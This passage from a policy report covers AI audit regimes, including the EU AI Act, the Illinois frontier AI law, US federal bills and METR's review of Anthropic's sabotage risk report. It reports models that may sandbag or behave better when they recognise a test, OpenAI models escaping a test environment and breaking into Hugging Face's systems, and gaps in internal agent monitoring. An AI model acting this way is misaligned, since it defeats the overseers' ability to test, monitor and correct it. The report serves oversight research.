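Systems already on the market get further relief. If the CV company starts selling its software in November 2027, it can continue without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. If it waits until January 2028, it needs the assessment first. This gives companies a reason to launch early, though most AI products change so often that the advantage may not last. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

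The Omnibus attributes the delay partly to missing standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, recounts that the Commission requested them from Europe's standards bodies in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published the first harmonised standard, which covers quality management in companies that provide AI systems, and they are still working on the rest. A biometrics provider can't use this standard to avoid a notified body, because the exemption depends on standards for the system itself, such as those on data and accuracy.

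Governments have also been slow to set up the national framework for assessors. *Article 28* of the AI Act requires each member state to have at least one authority to designate and monitor notified bodies. The Omnibus supplied a common list of codes for what each body is competent to assess, with categories for biometrics and for technologies such as generative AI. It also lets a body submit one application for designation under both the AI Act and a product law, if the product law has a suitable procedure. Bodies already designated to assess medical devices can check the AI requirements under that designation if it covered the relevant competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

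Biometric systems have no such shortcut. If neither the standards nor the newly designated bodies are ready by December 2027, a company with a new face-recognition system for private customers would need an outside assessor and might not find one.

### External evaluators for the most capable models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks. Developers of the most advanced ones can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show their compliance in another way.

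The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires outside testing. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, summarises the requirement. Qualified independent evaluators must assess the model for "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms such as help with making biological weapons. The company must give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity and a version with most of its safety measures removed. The evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality rules.

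These are evaluations rather than audits. The company chooses the outside evaluators, who test the model but don't have to check whether the company keeps its safety promises.

A company doesn't have to use outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment, or if the company can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception is realistic, given how few independent experts there are, but it rewards a company for being hard to work with, since an evaluator who turns down a contract because it allows too little time may help the company qualify.

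The company sends the AI Office its safety framework and, normally by the time it releases a model, a report on that model. Samwald and colleagues specify that this report includes any available reports from the external evaluators, subject to confidentiality, or explains why there were none. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies publish only high-level summaries when this is needed to reduce risks, and don't have to if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

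A company that classes its model as similarly safe can therefore avoid both the outside evaluation and the public summary. If the classification is wrong, the AI Office is the only outsider that could notice. It has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026, but it must judge the claim mostly from what the company sends.

### Should more systems need an outside assessor?

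The case for more outside assessment is that the Act lets companies assess their own systems where mistakes are hardest for outsiders to see. For example, rejected job applicants rarely learn how software ranked them, so they can't report its errors, and the employers that use it have little reason to look for them. The company that sells the software would lose sales if it concluded that its product didn't meet the Act's requirements. Article 43 lets the Commission extend assessment by notified bodies to the seven high-risk areas other than biometrics without a new law.

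The argument against requiring outside assessment is that it costs money and there aren't enough assessors. The Omnibus describes the burden of compliance as heavier than expected, and most EU companies are small. If every listed system needed a certificate, good products could wait behind bad ones while people kept using older software that nobody had assessed.

There is a real shortage of qualified assessors, and the Act helps to perpetuate it. Before extending outside assessment to more systems, the Commission must consider whether notified bodies have the capacity. But these bodies have little reason to recruit experts in hiring software while no hiring software needs a certificate. The Commission must also consider how well self-assessment works, but it will have little evidence because the files stay with the companies until an authority asks for them.

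Rechecking a random sample of self-assessed systems, as in Gujarat, would be cheaper than certifying every system. Suppose 2,000 listed systems reach the market each year and a full assessment takes two people three months. Assessing them all would take 1,000 full-time assessors, and rechecking 5% would take 50. The authorities would choose the systems and the assessors, and the results would show the Commission how often self-assessment fails.

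## Illinois and the US proposals for audits of frontier AI developers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check whether they keep their safety promises. The outside evaluators in the EU's code of practice don't have to check this. Under the Illinois act, the developer must publish the auditor's report but can redact it first, and the state receives only the redacted version.

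### Which companies need an audit

A company needs an audit if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that meets only the computing threshold, such as a start-up funded by investors, has to publish some basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need an auditor.

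From January 2027, large developers must register each year with the state's emergency management agency, which will publish a list of them. New York City has no list of the employers that must get a bias audit. A developer could still wrongly decide that it falls below the thresholds, but outsiders can at least estimate its revenue.

The Act covers only "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must have contributed to the incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The Act therefore does not cover a model that gives thousands of people bad medical advice, one at a time.

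From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages these risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles the risks of using its models internally.

The duty to hire an auditor starts on the same day, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. An auditor who began in January 2028 would have almost no record of compliance to examine, so the first useful reports probably won't appear until late that year or in 2029.

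### What the auditor must be and may see

The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, which can't depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in a few specialists.

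Illinois doesn't license auditors, limit how many years one firm can audit the same company, or recheck any audits. Even the certificates and the three-year limit in Gujarat's old scheme didn't keep auditors honest. It is also unclear whether a large consulting contract counts as a "financial interest" in Illinois, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act is explicit on this point.

The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published under the Act. To protect its secrets, the company can require her to read them on its premises and restrict her from taking notes or making copies. That is reasonable for the details of a security system. But without notes, she will find it harder to defend a finding that the company disputes, and a later reviewer will find it harder to check her work. The Act mentions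 only "materials", so she has no explicit right to interview engineers or test a model.

The audit report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviation and the company's reason for it, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The report must disclose who took part in the audit, their conflicts of interest, the methods used, and the type of information reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it.

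Under the Act, only the state's attorney general can sue a developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document, misleads the public about its compliance or breaks its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

### Keeping a promise and being safe

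The auditor judges whether the developer complies with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, which leave most of the content for the developer to decide. Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that scores above 60% on a test of how well it helps people make a dangerous virus. The auditor can check that the company tested every model and withheld any that scored above 60%, but she doesn't have to decide whether 60% is a safe limit or whether the test measures the danger at all. EY's audit of Facebook had the same weakness because it relied on the company's own definitions.

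This gives a company a reason to promise little. If it commits to two outside tests and carries out only one, it has deviated from its framework, but it probably wouldn't have if it had committed only to "appropriate testing". A company that fails an audit can also weaken its promise instead of changing its behaviour. It would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, so competitors, journalists and officials could at least see the change.

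There is still a decent case for starting with compliance. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US research institute, warns that governments that regulate AI too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. It favours letting companies design their own safeguards, making them disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it remains very hard to build tests that measure what assessors intend, and that there is little agreement on which risks matter most. Nobody can yet say with much confidence what score would mean a model is safe, but an auditor can already establish whether a company ran a test it promised to run.

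### The state's copy

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. It can remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the full report for as long as it has a frontier model in use, plus five years.

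The two state offices can also request the report, but under the Act they get it "with redactions". No state body has an explicit right to the full version, whereas regulators under the Digital Services Act get the full version automatically.

The gap is odd because the Illinois Act exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers in the state's possession from public-records requests. Legislators evidently expected the state to obtain some of these documents, and they removed one of the main objections to handing them over, that a rival or a journalist could then request them. The Act also requires developers to send the agency confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months, so there seems to be little reason not to trust the same officials with an audit report.

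Other powers might reach the full report, though none of them is certain:

- **A lawsuit over compliance.** If the attorney general sued a developer for breaking its framework, a court could order the company to produce the report as evidence. But she would need grounds to sue, and those might be in the passages she hasn't read.
- **A lawsuit over the redactions.** The Act permits only necessary cuts, and a company that publishes a report with excessive ones has arguably failed to publish a compliant document. A judge would probably have to read the full text to decide.
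- **Other laws.** The Act creates no subpoena power of its own, but it leaves existing rights and remedies intact. If the attorney general suspected that a company's summary had deceived its customers, she might be able to use consumer-protection law to demand the report.
- **Employees.** Staff who manage the risk of serious incidents can tell the attorney general or the agency if they reasonably believe that the company has violated the Act, and the company may not punish them for it. The protection doesn't cover the auditor.

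A company could also hand over the full report voluntarily. A company with a good report has little reason to withhold it, so officials might reasonably draw conclusions from a refusal, as airlines do when a code-share partner won't show its IOSA report.

### A finding about stolen weights

An invented case shows how these rules work together. A developer promises in its framework that nobody can copy an unreleased model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, without a colleague's approval. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The auditor examines 50 of the 400 accounts with access to the weights and finds that six of those 50 allow copying without approval. She records a material deviation and recommends closing the loophole.

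The company receives the report on 1 March 2029 and must publish its summary and the redacted report by 31 March. It has good reason to remove the names of the systems and the method of bypassing approval, because these would help a thief. It may also replace the whole finding with a note that it has withheld a passage on access controls for cybersecurity reasons. The state gets the same redacted copy as other readers, so none of them can tell whether the passage described a failure or a well-designed control.

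The company can't claim in its summary that it complied fully, because the Illinois Act forbids materially misleading statements about compliance. But it could write that the auditor "made recommendations on information security", which is true and tells the reader almost nothing. The company chooses what to leave out, and the Act doesn't require the auditor to confirm that what remains is fair. The GAO's standards on omissions from government audits would be a useful model.

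The Act doesn't require the company to close the loophole by a particular date, or the auditor to return to check. If the six accounts are still open at the next audit, the auditor can report them again. Meanwhile, the company is violating its own framework, and the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million if she knew about it.

Suppose a thief then uses one of the accounts to copy the weights. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours, but the Act counts theft of weights as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Illinois might therefore learn of neither the weakness nor the theft unless an employee reported them.

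The framework's wording also affects what the auditor finds. If the developer had promised only "strong access controls", the auditor might have looked at the same six accounts and found no deviation.

### California and New York

The two state laws on frontier AI that came before Illinois's, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, do not require audits. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose with each new model how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer can satisfy the disclosure rule by reporting that outside evaluators played little part. The Illinois law imposes the same two duties and adds an audit.

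*Trust but Verify* argues that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. In the meantime, California and New York may benefit from the Illinois law without taking any action themselves. The same few companies operate in all three states and will have to post their Illinois reports online, so officials in other states can compare the reports with what the companies have said there.

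### The federal FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal began in June 2026 as a broad discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the draft, which combined published frameworks with independent verification and whistleblower protection, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. On 23 July, the two representatives and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier AI as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The bill's July text has two levels of outside scrutiny.

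The bill would require large developers to have a yearly compliance audit. Its wording follows the Illinois Act closely, but the differences mostly favour the auditor, who has a right to question staff and examine systems as well as read documents. The thresholds are $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, so the bill would cover some well-funded start-ups that the Illinois Act does not. Fines are up to $1 million for each violation, and every day counts as another violation, so a developer that went a year without an audit could be fined up to $365 million.

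The July text is unclear about who can read the full compliance report. One clause lets a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, request the redacted report. Another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts for publication. Read together, the clauses give the Under Secretary the full report and the US attorney general only the redacted one.

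Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire an "independent verification organisation". The developer chooses from organisations that the Under Secretary has licensed after examining their methods, staff and independence from the AI industry. The organisation judges whether the developer's safeguards are adequate and whether the developer follows its own framework.

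It reports at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer therefore can't negotiate over a finished report before the government sees it, although it could still argue with the verifier over earlier drafts. If the verifier submitted a report on 1 March 2029, the deadlines would run as follows:

- **15 March:** The developer tells the verifier what it has done or will do about each recommendation.
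- **22 March:** The verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
- **31 March:** The developer sends the Under Secretary its response, including the verifier's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted report.

If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development or use.

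The developer in the weights example couldn't hide the six accounts from the government under these rules. It could still cut the finding from the public version, but a state attorney general who had signed up to receive reports could challenge that. The Under Secretary would then have 30 days to rule. The developer would also have to report the theft, even if no one was hurt.

### Can a verifier judge whether a model is safe?

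The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits over a year, and the worst plausible accident would cost $1 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk if the chance of the accident that year is below 2%, because 2% of $1 trillion is $20 billion. Two honest verifiers could easily put that chance at 0.1% and 5%, and nobody has enough data to say who is closer. A developer that expects this disagreement will want to hire the verifier who gives the lower estimate.

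The bill gives the Under Secretary some ways to discourage that. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. If a different organisation did the extra assessment, it could work like the colleges' repeat readings in Gujarat, but the bill doesn't require that. Catastrophes are also rare, so a lenient verifier could keep its licence for years before an accident exposed it.

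Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, supports the bill because it would create a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes", according to a statement published by Capitol Releases. That accountability would come almost entirely from the licence, because the bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except where wilful misconduct leads to death or serious injury. This protection is reasonable, since fear of lawsuits might keep verifiers away from the riskiest models. Competition is harder to defend, because developers would choose their own verifiers, as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors before the trial.

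Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, criticises the bill from an accountant's point of view. He calls it a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. A verifier who arrives months after a release may find only the company's later explanation of why it thought the model was safe.

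The AI company Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico obtained and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and would have to report certain imminent risks to it within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay their evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Anthropic called these sensible policies that Congress should act on. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder.

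### Government evaluators inside the companies

There are few enough frontier developers that the government could assess them itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there are roughly five frontier labs and argues that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than an industry of private assessors built from scratch.

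The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy are sponsoring the bill. In a press release from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself", and Maloy says companies should show they have "done their homework" before wide release.

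A resident evaluator would avoid several of the problems with hired auditors. The company couldn't replace her with a friendlier one, and because she would work for the government, it wouldn't need a right to her report. She would also see ordinary practice all year. In the weights example, she might notice the six accounts the week they appeared, and could check the following week whether the company had closed them. Unlike the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, she wouldn't depend on the company for her job.

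She could still become too close to the people she works beside, or hope to join the company later for several times her salary. Engineers might also say less in front of her than to an auditor bound by confidentiality. Finding enough evaluators is a harder problem. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that requiring a government assessment before release is effective only if the agency has the staff and tools to keep pace with every new model. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department's AI centre pay technical experts more than the normal government scale, which would help, though AI companies would probably still pay more.

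### The dispute over state laws

The fiercest objections to the federal proposals concern their effect on state laws like Illinois's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June draft would have blocked for three years any state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, said in a story carried by ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry and labour groups too.

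*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* objected that the July bill would displace the California, New York and Illinois laws and that it had dropped the protection for whistleblowers. Obernolte argues that a single national law would give developers the clear rules they need. According to a summary cited in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would avoid a patchwork of state regulations.

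Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer reported in early December that neither the revised version nor the SAFE AI Act would override stronger state laws. The revised bill also sets no binding federal safety standards. Neither proposal had become law by 4 December 2026, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start even if Congress passed it.

| Scheme | Who picks the auditor | Which officials get the full report | Status in early December 2026 |
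|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Developer | None by explicit right | Law, with audits from 2028 |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No audit required | No audit required | Law |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (July text) | Developer | Under Secretary | Bill, since revised |
| FRONTIER Act, verification (July text) | Developer, from licensed organisations | Under Secretary at once, US attorney general on request | Bill, since revised |
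| SAFE AI Act | Federal government | Federal government, presumably | Discussion draft |

Illinois has already prepared for a federal law. Its agency can designate federal rules that are at least equivalent to the state's, including on audits, and a developer that follows them then counts as complying with the Illinois Act. One audit could therefore satisfy both governments, which answers much of the complaint about a patchwork. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could also sign up to receive the verifiers' reports. The text doesn't make clear whether they would receive the full reports. If they did, Illinois would learn more about a developer that followed the federal law than about one that followed the state law.

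## Frontier AI companies: privately arranged reviews and a proposed audit standard

Illinois won't require audits of frontier AI developers until 2028. For now, outsiders usually need a developer's invitation to see how it handles safety. Brundage and colleagues note that when a review involves non-public information, the developer has a lot of influence over when it happens, what it covers and what anyone publishes about it.

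### How a company arranges a review

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier AI developers, describes three ways its members use outside assessors. An assessor can confirm the company's own work, for example by rerunning a test on which the model came close to a danger threshold. An assessor can also test the same safety claim by a different method, or supply expertise the company lacks, for instance in biological weapons. This last role is closer to contract work than to an audit, because the company isn't asking the assessor to check its claims.

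The company and the assessor agree terms in a contract, which is usually confidential and different each time. Brundage and colleagues reviewed the practice as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators could only query the model through an application programming interface (API), as ordinary customers do. A few got earlier or deeper access. Some companies didn't name the evaluators they had used. OpenAI has published excerpts from its pre-release testing agreements.

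### METR and the Opus 4.6 risk report

One review from early 2026 is publicly documented in unusual detail. Anthropic had written a report on the "sabotage risk" of its model Claude Opus 4.6, the risk that the model, acting on its own, does something that later contributes to a catastrophe. For example, it might hide a flaw in code or corrupt its successors' training data. Anthropic gave the report to Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a research group funded by donations.

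METR had already reviewed a similar report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic published as practice for obligations it might later face under its own safety policy.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives most of the dates for the second review:

- **11 February:** Anthropic shared the full report, marking the passages it proposed to cut from the public version.
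- **25 February:** METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review.
- **3 March:** Anthropic sent back a revised report.
- **4 March:** METR submitted two reviews, one of each version, for Anthropic to check before publication.
- **12 March:** METR published both.

A small METR team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and in comments on the document. The team asked about more than two dozen points and read a draft of Anthropic's internal review.

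METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but had two major objections to the reasoning. One was that Anthropic hadn't sufficiently analysed the possibility that a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. The other was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model couldn't do. For instance, Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether the model could be made to replace a junior researcher within three months, and reported that none thought so. METR pointed out that five of them had first answered that this was likely or already possible. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

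The original survey answers were in Anthropic's public documents, so any careful reader could have made that criticism. Other parts of the review depended on what Anthropic told METR privately. Anthropic scans a model's training tasks for any that reward seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, and that staff had checked those by hand and found that they looked no worse than the rest. METR then downgraded its concern from significant to minor. Anthropic also admitted flaws in a test of how well the model could carry out secret side tasks, and said the model was probably worse at them than reported. That made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about Anthropic's other experiments.

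Buck, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls it "evidence-laundering" when a reviewer's conclusion relies on facts that the report doesn't state. He doesn't mean the term as a criticism. METR avoided this where it could by publishing facts such as the 4%. But it dropped one minor objection after Anthropic privately explained why the model had become less likely to refuse safety research tasks. METR didn't share that explanation, so readers have to trust its judgement on the point.

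### The redactions and the veto

Anthropic cut five passages from the public version of its report. METR read all five and considered what kind of material they contained and whether Anthropic's stated reasons for cutting them were right. It also considered whether the cuts balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of the missing text was relevant to METR's disagreements.

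Anthropic had justified four cuts as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that Anthropic should also have cited operational security for the public-safety cut. It thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. It judged that publishing all five passages would have hurt Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk. In its review of the pilot, METR (2025) had also found the cuts justified on balance.

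This check is worth copying, and the Illinois Act doesn't require it. It lets the public learn whether a company has used confidentiality to hide bad news, without revealing the confidential text. However, METR applied it only to the passages that Anthropic had cut, and did not examine whether Anthropic should have included the information from their private exchanges in the report.

A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic remove sensitive information from METR's review, and METR reworded one minor point about how the model's training had changed. Anthropic could also veto publication because the process was still a pilot. METR disclosed this veto power and wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

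A veto matters even if nobody uses it. If companies block critical reviews and release only favourable ones, readers will conclude that the industry is safer than it is. Anthropic did let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if the review had never appeared.

METR (2026) recommends that readers use its review of Anthropic's original report rather than its later review of the revised one. METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones because of Anthropic's revisions, so the later review makes the company's first attempt look better than it was. With both reviews, a reader can see what Anthropic changed under outside pressure. The IOSA registry, by contrast, doesn't show what an airline had to fix.

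### Reviews inside the companies

A reviewer who reads a company's report still has to take the company's word for much of what happens inside. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early attempts to go further by putting evaluators in company offices with access similar to an employee's.

In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The investigators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to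 hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents.

After the reviews in March and the summer, the chief executives of both companies promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive promised an ongoing arrangement. Charnock and colleagues want firm terms attached to these promises. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information but not criticism, and the evaluators would state whether any cut affected their conclusions. They would take serious unresolved problems to the board or a similar body, and then to the government if that did not resolve them.

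These terms would remove the veto, but a chief executive who made the promise voluntarily can withdraw it, most easily just after a bad report.

### Government testing

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test some frontier models before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, this testing has uncovered safety problems that developers then fixed. In some tests, the two bodies have had more access than most private evaluators get, including access to internal documents and the models' step-by-step reasoning.

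The institutes give developers fuller results privately and give the public a shorter account. Security is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack, but not information about the quality of the test. According to *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), evaluators should share enough for others to judge a test's quality and limits, and to repeat it where feasible.

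Developers take part in this testing voluntarily. When CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute, Scale AI evaluated models for it and advertised that developers could test with Scale and "choose whether to share the results" with the government. Developers could therefore withhold worrying results, which would have made their models look safer to officials than the full results indicated.

### AEF-1, a standard for evaluators

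In December 2025, evaluators published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum terms for their own work. Transluce's event page, *AI Evaluator Forum*, announces the standard's release and the launch of a network of independent evaluation groups. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites the standard by its full title, "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations".

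Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise the conditions for independent evaluation. Evaluators must at least be free to ask the model anything, and ideally can also see its internals. They need enough time, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results. Brundage and colleagues add that AEF-1 bars payment that depends on the findings and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest.

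AEF-1 also covers whether readers learn who the evaluators were, what they examined, and how the company limited access and publication. METR's review of Opus 4.6 would do well on disclosure, since it disclosed even the veto. But the veto is hard to reconcile with the evaluators' control over how they present their results.

The standard is voluntary and applies to one evaluation at a time, so an evaluator that meets every condition may never be invited back. Adan and colleagues therefore ask who controls the models, computers and money that an evaluation depends on. In a 2025 joint exercise among government institutes, Kenya's institute wrote test tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the UK led the testing. There is no record of Kenya running a model. Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African projects, in which evaluators who designed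 their own tests but didn't control the infrastructure were at most partially independent.

### What companies tell one another

An AI company could learn a lot from another's audit findings, but AI companies have no equivalent of the IOSA library of reports. The closest thing is the Frontier Model Forum, whose mandate includes helping the field share information, according to Tech Policy Press. In 2025 its member companies signed an agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities.

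This resembles the warnings that nuclear operators exchange about equipment failures. If one company discovers a new way around its safeguards, the others can test their own models before attackers try it. But unlike INPO, the forum doesn't send review teams to its members or rate them, so if a member ignores a warning, the others may never know.

Comparing companies openly might make them less willing to share information. Buck argues that a developer has more to lose by giving private information to an assessor if the assessor will rank that developer against its competitors. He says METR left some information in its *Frontier Risk Report* unattributed and deliberately made comparisons very hard. This probably makes it easier for companies to cooperate, but a customer can't use such a report to choose between them.

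### Auditing the whole company

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a more ambitious system, in which auditors would examine the company as a whole. They think an auditor can assess one model correctly and still badly misjudge the company's risks. The auditor might approve the flagship model while the company runs a riskier one internally, or test it before the company gives it a new tool or loosens a filter. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may still help if someone splits the task across several. A company may also protect its public service well but leave its unreleased models easy to steal.

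The auditors would therefore examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. Checking the hardware can reveal activity that nobody mentioned. Suppose a company's declared projects account for only 70% of the computing power it used last year. The rest might have gone to routine research or to a large model that the auditors haven't heard about. If the company can't explain the gap, either it doesn't know what its staff are doing or it is withholding information from the auditors.

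Interviews and internal records would show whether people follow the written rules. If the rules require a safety team to approve every release, for example, the auditors can ask its members what happened the last time they objected.

### Four levels of assurance

A full examination of this kind would be slow and expensive, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The cost figures are their own rough estimates.

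| Level | Access | Duration | Cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | API access to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Abilities that take skill to draw out, practice that departs from the documents, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals, records of decisions, interviews across the company | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they didn't sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
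| AAL-3, high | All models in full, authority to examine anything | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion, compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Verification down to the chips, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Completely new methods of evasion |

At the lower levels, auditors look for mistakes and assume that the company isn't trying to deceive them. At AAL-4, they no longer assume this. Brundage and colleagues model this level on arms-control verification, and think the United States and China might one day need it to check compliance with an agreement on AI safety.

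They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Money shouldn't be the main obstacle, since Illinois will require audits only of companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

### One claim at two levels

Suppose a developer states that its model cannot assist a novel cyberattack, meaning one that uses an unpublished weakness. After what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face, this would be a bold claim for a leading developer, and customers would want someone to check it. The numbers in this example are invented.

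In an AAL-1 audit, the auditors have three weeks and API access. They can test several versions of the model, with the safety filters on or off. They give the model 200 private hacking tasks, and it fails them all. They also read the company's documents and interview a few key staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest the auditors might then report that, within a three-week evaluation using API access, they found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks.

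That is much weaker than "cannot". If the attempts are independent, 200 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.5%. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would succeed about 100 times. An expert might also get better results with cleverer instructions or extra tools.

The model may even have recognised the test and underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research (2026), another evaluation group, argues that models' growing ability to tell tests from real use undermines the assessments some AI laws require.

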